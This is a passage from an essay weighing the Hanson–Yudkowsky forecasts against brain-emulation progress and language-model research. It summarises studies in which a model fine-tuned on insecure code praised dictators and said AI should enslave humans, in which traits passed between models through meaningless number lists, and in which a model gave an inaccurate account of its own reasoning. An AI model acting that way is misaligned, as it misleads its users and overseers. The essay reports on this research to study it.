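| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce some activity in patches of cortex |
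| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Run at near-human scale with greatly simplified cells |

A fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as a worm has, and biologists mapped it 38 years after they mapped the worm's neurons. A mouse has 500 times as many as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. These ratios are a poor guide to how long the remaining steps will take, since the tools keep improving, but they give an idea of the cost. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse would cost $7 billion and mapping a person $8.6 trillion. That price comes from zebrafish larvae, and mammal neurons are larger and more tangled. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try emulation once it cost under a billion dollars. For the map alone to cost less than that, the price would have to fall to about one cent a neuron.

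Mapping has no obvious physical limit, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Recording neural activity is harder. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no technology coming that could record all 70 million of the mouse's neurons at once. They therefore want researchers to learn how to predict what a cell does from its structure and molecules in worms, fish and flies, and then apply those rules to mammals. The largest unknown in the programme is probably whether such rules exist and carry over.

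Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Current mapping projects aim to map pieces of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain, over about five years. Eon could certainly run a network with 70 million units by 2028, but it's hard to see where it would get a wiring diagram of the whole brain.

### Does a brain come apart into copyable pieces?

Everything so far assumes that engineers can ignore detail below some level. The New Atlantis questioned this in December 2009, after an IBM project led to claims about a simulated cat brain. Its argument, like Lee's later objection to porting a brain, starts from the premise that nobody designed the brain in separate layers, as engineers design computers. The magazine argued that we can't know what a simulation may leave out until we know which of the brain's physical properties are irrelevant, and that tiny errors in the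 basic unit might add up to very different behaviour.

A physicist replied in the comments that computers can simulate a jet engine even though it isn't a computer either. He argued that you can model a physical system that has no program or neat layers, as long as you know the physics. He added that neurons are so noisy that a brain must tolerate small errors in any one of them. The magazine replied that this may well be true, but it doesn't identify which details are noise.

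The physicist is right that a brain that obeys known physics can, in principle, be modelled at some level. But that level might be too fine for any computer to handle, so the magazine's doubt on that point was reasonable. Experiments have since begun to show how much detail a model needs. Shiu's model left out almost all detail below the level of the neuron and still predicted how a fly starts to feed. Randi's measurements in the worm showed that leaving out the drifting chemicals gives wrong answers about which cells affect which. There may be no single cut-off, since a feeding reflex might survive much cruder modelling than the tax lawyer's memory of her clients or her affection for them.

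### Which came first

Hanson began polling AI researchers in 2012, and the fourteen years since then are less than 4 percent of the 372 years their replies implied. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, a network trained mostly on text, had passed a simulated bar exam. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and a year later both companies reported gold-medal scores, with five of the six problems solved. By late 2026 people were routinely using such models to write software and draft contracts. At the pace Hanson's respondents reported, none of this should have happened so soon, though exams are easier than jobs and people still argue about how close these systems are to human level.

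So Hanson was almost certainly wrong to expect emulation first. For that to happen now, researchers would have to get from a partial model of a worm to a working copy of a person before trained networks make whatever progress they still need. Yudkowsky's guess in November 2007, that the first system to do what the brain does would not be a copy of its biology, has held up much better. Eon also seems to accept that AI will come first, since its slogan, "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", describes a world that already has superintelligence.

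Hanson, who expected the cell models to take longest, was closer to right than the roadmap about what would delay emulation. A single graphics chip can now do the roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second that a simple model of a mouse brain needs, and a handful of chips would have enough memory to hold the model. Researchers lack the data for it, both the wiring and the properties of the cells. Cheap hardware therefore became available well before anyone could use it to emulate a brain, and AI researchers used the same kind of chip to train their networks.

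His forecast for AI was wrong, but his forecast that emulation would take about a century could still be right, since more than eighty years remain counting from 2008. Nothing found since then shows that emulation is impossible. The field has fewer than 500 dedicated people and has moved slowly, but it has mapped a fly's brain, and AI is making such maps cheaper. If emulations are ever built, trained neural networks will probably have traced the neurons in the brain scans used to make them.

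Hanson now advises Eon, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026). Mindplex reported that he reposted Hayworth's criticism of the company's claim, which suggests that he shared the doubt about the fly but doesn't show when he now expects a person to be uploaded. He had already changed his argument for kinship with machines by then. In Quillette in 2023, he based it on the tendencies people are giving to AIs, which doesn't require ems to come first, or at all.

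## What language models show about content, architecture and closeness to humans

Language models have overtaken brain emulation, and they learned mostly from human writing. This makes them a good test of Hanson's second argument, that what a mind inherits matters more than its basic design.

### How a language model learns

A language model begins as a network with random settings. Engineers show it a stretch of text, have it guess the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the settings so that the token that really came next would have seemed more likely. The penalty for each guess is

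loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss is 1.39. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Nobody explains to the model what a capital is. It gets better at naming capitals because that lowers the loss.

Engineers repeat this on a huge scale. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models it released in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A child might hear or read 100 million words by age thirteen, about a hundred-thousandth as many.

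At this stage the model will continue any text, including a lie or an insult. Engineers then train it on examples of how a helpful assistant answers. They also have it write many answers, get people or other models to rate them, and train it to write more like the highly rated ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers instead.

This route needs no brain scan and no theory of intelligence, and neither side described it in 2008. Hanson expected machines to get human content from hand-built databases, shared software or ems. Language models come close to combining three of the shortcuts that Yudkowsky criticised: using neural networks, running them on supercomputers, and getting common-sense facts from the Internet.

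The closest anyone came to describing language models was a scenario that Yudkowsky thought unlikely but couldn't rule out. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, programmers with "partial insight" build a mind that does many tasks very well but can't redesign itself. They improve it smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. Yudkowsky said that this would count against his view to some degree.

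### "A whole lot of content"

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, judges the debate's predictions by whose readers would have been less surprised by later events, and concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. This method relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's 2022 post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, noted that explaining afterwards why events were less surprising on your view isn't much harder than rationalising the view in the first place. So it helps to check what Yudkowsky and Hanson originally wrote.

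Hanson predicted that "AI just won't happen without a whole lot of content." The retrospective counts this among the predictions that are hard to call, but its evidence mostly favours him. The most general AI systems of the time learned from a large share of everything people had written, and their builders worried about whether 5 or 15 percent of the material should be computer code. Google's PaLM 2 report listed 18 people as working on data, more than it listed for architecture.

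Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. He pointed out that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had improved the system. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

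The retrospective is right that DeepMind's StarCraft II player needed human data to get started, since it began by imitating recorded human games. But it is wrong to say the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 player, which learned by self-play, although its engineers scripted some choices and gave it points for intermediate goals that people think are useful. Go and Dota also have a clear winner, so a program can learn from the results of its own games, and nobody has found a similar way to learn a subject like tax law.

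At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that although animals have existed for millions of years longer than humans, we outcompete them because of our architecture. Hanson offered a contrary thought experiment in which a group of people are given better brains and left in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more accumulated culture.

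Evidence from language models supports both points, and Hanson's a little more. A network with the best current design can't do anything useful without training text, though the learning programs of 2008 would have gained much less from the same text. But inherited content may matter most at the beginning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had already learned from text. DeepSeek then trained it on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, without human examples of how to reason through them. Its score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its reasoning also became harder to read and switched between languages, which made it less like the human writing it had first learned from.

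### "Pure fantasy"

Hanson was less accurate about how AIs would acquire their content. He called the hope that raw data and the right architecture would be enough "pure fantasy". According to Davis's comment, Hanson also forecast that AIs able to use Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, would be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings". That forecast was clearly wrong, since language models learned from random human writings without needing Cyc.

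Hanson could reply that human writing isn't raw data, because writers have already decided what is worth mentioning and what to call it. When he described how a baby learns, he counted parents who point out useful patterns as part of its inheritance, and a library serves much the same purpose. This reply has some merit, and it explains why his first claim held up so well. But his second claim still fails, because he expected people to have to organise the knowledge for the machine, and a fairly simple network organised it unaided.

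One commenter on the retrospective went further, arguing that Hanson's whole outlook implied that deep learning (training large neural networks on a lot of data) couldn't work, because he expected each skill to need custom engineering. The retrospective's author accepted that this could be another point for Yudkowsky. So did Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who wrote under Jotto999's post that Yudkowsky looked unusually good on general-purpose engineering. Christiano also gave an OpenAI model ten of the string puzzles associated with Melanie Mitchell, who had given Hanson the 5 percent figure for analogical reasoning. The model got nine right, though nobody had built it a module for analogies.

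Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson didn't think something like GPT-3 should exist, and that he himself had argued for simple designs that generalise widely. The retrospective's author searched the book for that argument and didn't find it. Yudkowsky did write that a machine with roughly human performance in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. Models that can draft a contract and then debug a program fit that claim about breadth well.

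### Relearning or importing

Yudkowsky expected each new program to "redo all the cognitive work of learning on its own" instead of importing ready-made knowledge. The retrospective calls Hanson the clear winner on this point. AI designs have converged, mostly on a type of network called the transformer, and developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can also average the settings of two image generators and get a sensible blend of both.

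This verdict astonished several commenters. One said that developers mostly retrain systems from scratch and throw away a surprising amount. Another thought that exchanging knowledge between two language models was nearly impossible. Others replied that averaging does work on language models if they share a starting point and early training. One proposed test was to join half of an English-only model to half of a Japanese-only model and see whether a simple connection between them could translate. Its proposer expected this to work, because researchers had already linked separate image and language models with very simple connections, but didn't know of anyone who had tried it.

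Yudkowsky and Hanson had different developers in mind. As Yudkowsky expected, a laboratory building a new flagship model usually starts from random parameters and a very large amount of text. A company that wants a legal assistant adapts a model that someone else has trained and that already handles English. Far more organisations adapt models than build them, so Hanson's picture describes more of the industry, while Yudkowsky's describes how new models are made.

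Language models also learn from one another's writing. Hobbyists improved Meta's early Llama models by training them on text from GPT-4. Because such text is ordinary language, learning from it may help keep machines close to people. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, showed that models can also pass on traits through text that means nothing to a human reader. The researchers made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different origins. Yudkowsky's worry about two AIs whose thoughts are in different languages looks reasonable for such models, though he had thought that even identical programs would struggle to share thoughts.

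### Neural networks and understanding

In Yudkowsky's dialogue of December 2008, a man outside the field asks Yudkowsky whether he is using neural networks, and he answers "I think emphatically not". He was explaining his own research plans, but he also didn't include neural networks among the shortcuts he conceded would eventually work. Someone who took his advice in 2008 would have avoided neural networks, the method that later succeeded.

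He also underestimated the computing power needed. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. The retrospective dates the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that its makers could make much larger by training it on graphics chips. The retrospective also estimates that between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms made training about 44 times as efficient, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

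The strongest reply in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that researchers in 2008 could have put together enough hardware within a year if they had been given the recipe for a small working language model, but would have needed many years if they had been given today's chips and no recipe. Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run a decent model once somebody else has paid to train it. Both points are fair, and they narrow the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. They don't remove it, because Yudkowsky was talking about a mind that could learn on a desktop computer, and a laptop running a finished model isn't learning much.

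Hanson was much more accurate in 2011, when he looked back on the Jane Street debate. He wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and he expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Language models are not superintelligences, but this is otherwise a good description of how companies built them over the following decade.

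Yudkowsky's dialogue contained a warning as well as a plan: "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good." The success of neural networks doesn't resolve this problem. Engineers know exactly how they adjust a model's settings, but a finished model has billions of them, and nobody can tell from inspecting them what it will do in a new situation. This matters more to the question of closeness than the forecast does, because builders trained the models on human content in bulk and have to find out afterwards which human traits the models absorbed.

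### Signs of closeness

Researchers can compare a language model with a brain by recording someone's brain activity as they read sentences and feeding the same sentences to the model. They then fit a simple rule that predicts the brain's responses from the model's internal activity, and test the rule on sentences they did not use to fit it.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared models of eight sizes with the brain's language areas at 34 points during training. The match improved as the models learned grammar, and had much less to do with how well they learned facts and reasoning. Once the models were better than people at predicting words, further improvement no longer brought them reliably closer to the brain. Models seem to become more like us until they reach human skill, and then to develop in some other way.

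Also in 2025, Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did. The further training also made the model's internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans, though the team hadn't trained it on any.

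The characters a model can play are a third kind of evidence. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. When asked about other things, the model sometimes praised dictators or said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave such answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that drove this behaviour. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Apparently the model had learned what villains are like from human writing, and training it to do one bad thing made it act like a villain.

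The most ambitious claim about internal design came from Anthropic in July 2026, when *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues) compared a model with a well-known theory of the brain. The theory holds that the brain does most of its work automatically, and only a small part of that work enters a shared "workspace", where we can talk about it and reason with it. For example, the circuits that adjust your posture as you read are outside the workspace, while a deliberate plan to go shopping is inside it (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

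The team built a tool to look for something similar. It measures how each piece of a model's internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, which picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on a blog about the mind, reports that these concepts have all five properties the team was looking for. They lie in a band of middle layers in the network.

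This would be a real similarity of design that nobody put there on purpose. But the tool finds concepts by their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. It is more interesting that the model also reasons with them, though even that may have little to do with learning from people. Any system that has to combine many kinds of knowledge into one stream of output might need a place to bring them together. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their view is expert but not independent, because they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey beforehand and Anthropic revised its report partly in response.

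### Signs of distance

Comparisons between language models and the brain depend heavily on how researchers do them, as Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 with three widely used sets of recordings. Earlier studies had shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Brain signals drift slowly, so two moments a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading, and shuffling can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. When Feghhi's team shuffled the data in the same way, a feature that recorded only closeness in time did better than the language models. They also found that untrained networks matched the brain only because the networks' activity reflected sentence length and position in the passage. A high score can therefore mean very little, and any claim of closeness needs to be checked against simple features like these.

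Centaur has a similar problem. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave it a memory test on which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled up to 256. A model can predict the choices people usually make without having the limits that lead people to make them.

Language models also make mistakes that are odd by human standards. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51 percent right when the answer was a likely string of words, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. A person who knows the rule can decode an unlikely string almost as easily as a likely one, though more slowly. OpenAI's later o1 model did much better, but it still did best when the answer was likely.

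In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People are often wrong about how they think too, but the model was describing a human method it had learned from human writing, while it had learned to do the addition itself in a different way.

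Even the villain experiment is evidence on both sides. The model drew on a very human idea of wickedness, but writing careless code doesn't lead human programmers to praise dictators. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 against predicting what an AI will do by imagining yourself in its place, and that method would have got this result badly wrong.

### A predictor of people, or a descendant

Yudkowsky's main reply to anyone who infers from human training text that models are close to human minds is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post from April 2023. He gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's writer could pick two primes and multiply them. A model processes the text from left to right, so it gets the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Factoring is far harder than multiplying, and nobody knows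 a practical way to do it for large enough numbers. Predicting exactly what a person will write can therefore take more intelligence than writing it. Yudkowsky concluded that the task is different from being human and harder, so it would be surprising if a system that got good at it ended up thinking as humans do.

Commenters on the retrospective had a version of this argument. One said that training on human text must give diminishing returns, since even a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would be less intelligent than a person. Another answered that predicting text requires modeling whatever produced it, including the parts of the world it describes. The first replied that a difficult task doesn't necessarily produce useful abilities, just as a fusion plant is harder to build than a fission plant but may not be better.

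Yudkowsky is right that perfect prediction would take superhuman ability, but that establishes less about actual models, which are far from perfect. Doing some of what a grieving widow's mind does might be the most efficient way for them to predict what she will write next, and the persona experiments suggest that models do learn something like this. The addition example suggests that they also learn nonhuman methods wherever those work better. His argument gives good reason to expect a mixture of humanlike and nonhuman methods, with the humanlike share possibly shrinking as models improve.

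He took the argument further with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that engineers grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, and that you can't count on a grown mind to want what you trained it for. Their example is our taste in food. Evolution in effect trained our ancestors to seek out energy, but people ended up liking sweetness and went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. An AI that has learned to talk like a kind person might similarly care about something that only went along with kindness in training.

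The argument gives strong support to the claim that training can miss its target, but it is weaker as a forecast of how far training will miss. Parents also shape children through words and approval without understanding their brains, and most children grow up to care about other people. But a language model has only the words to learn from, without the human brain that a child starts with.

Hanson sees language models as the descendants he described in Quillette in 2023, which inherit our tendencies and pass them on. This view is easier to accept now than it was in 2008, since nearly everything language models know came from people. But his standard for a descendant is also easier to meet, because a model that learned from our stories could share none of our goals and still count as one.

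The retrospective puts Hanson's estimate of the chance of doom from AI below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99 percent. Commenters objected that the two men mean different things by "doom". One recalled Hanson giving about a 30 percent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another said that Hanson expects AIs to replace us eventually anyway, only more slowly, and that most people would call his optimistic future a catastrophe.

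### Where they still differ

A language model's knowledge comes from people, and Yudkowsky and Hanson have little left to dispute about that. Yudkowsky denies that we can infer the model's goals from this shared origin. Hanson thinks it gives us a reason to care about these machines whatever their goals are, much as people care about great-grandchildren they will never meet.

The evidence on internal design is mixed, and neither man's argument depends on it. If the finding that language models have a workspace like ours holds up, it would surprise Yudkowsky and help researchers see what a model is processing. Hanson never claimed that AIs would have brains like ours. His 2008 sketch described AIs with human content in new architectures. Language models roughly fit that description, but they arrived without the ems he expected to come first.

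Language models have impressed people most by behaving like humans, which is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky trusts least. He expects a good predictor to sound human in familiar situations whatever is going on inside it, so the useful tests are unfamiliar situations, such as a long task that nobody is watching or a chance to gain something people would refuse. Hanson gives more weight to ordinary conduct because he expects AIs to live under laws, contracts and competition, which also constrain people without anybody checking what they privately want.

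Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagree about values as much as they did in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks training has almost certainly failed to give language models human values, and that a powerful AI with other values would leave nothing we care about. Hanson thinks the models have inherited many of our values for now. If researchers learned to read a model's values directly and found that they included friendship and fair dealing, Yudkowsky would have to admit that training had worked better than he expected. Hanson would be pleased, but he would still expect the model's successors to develop different values in time, as he expects of human descendants.
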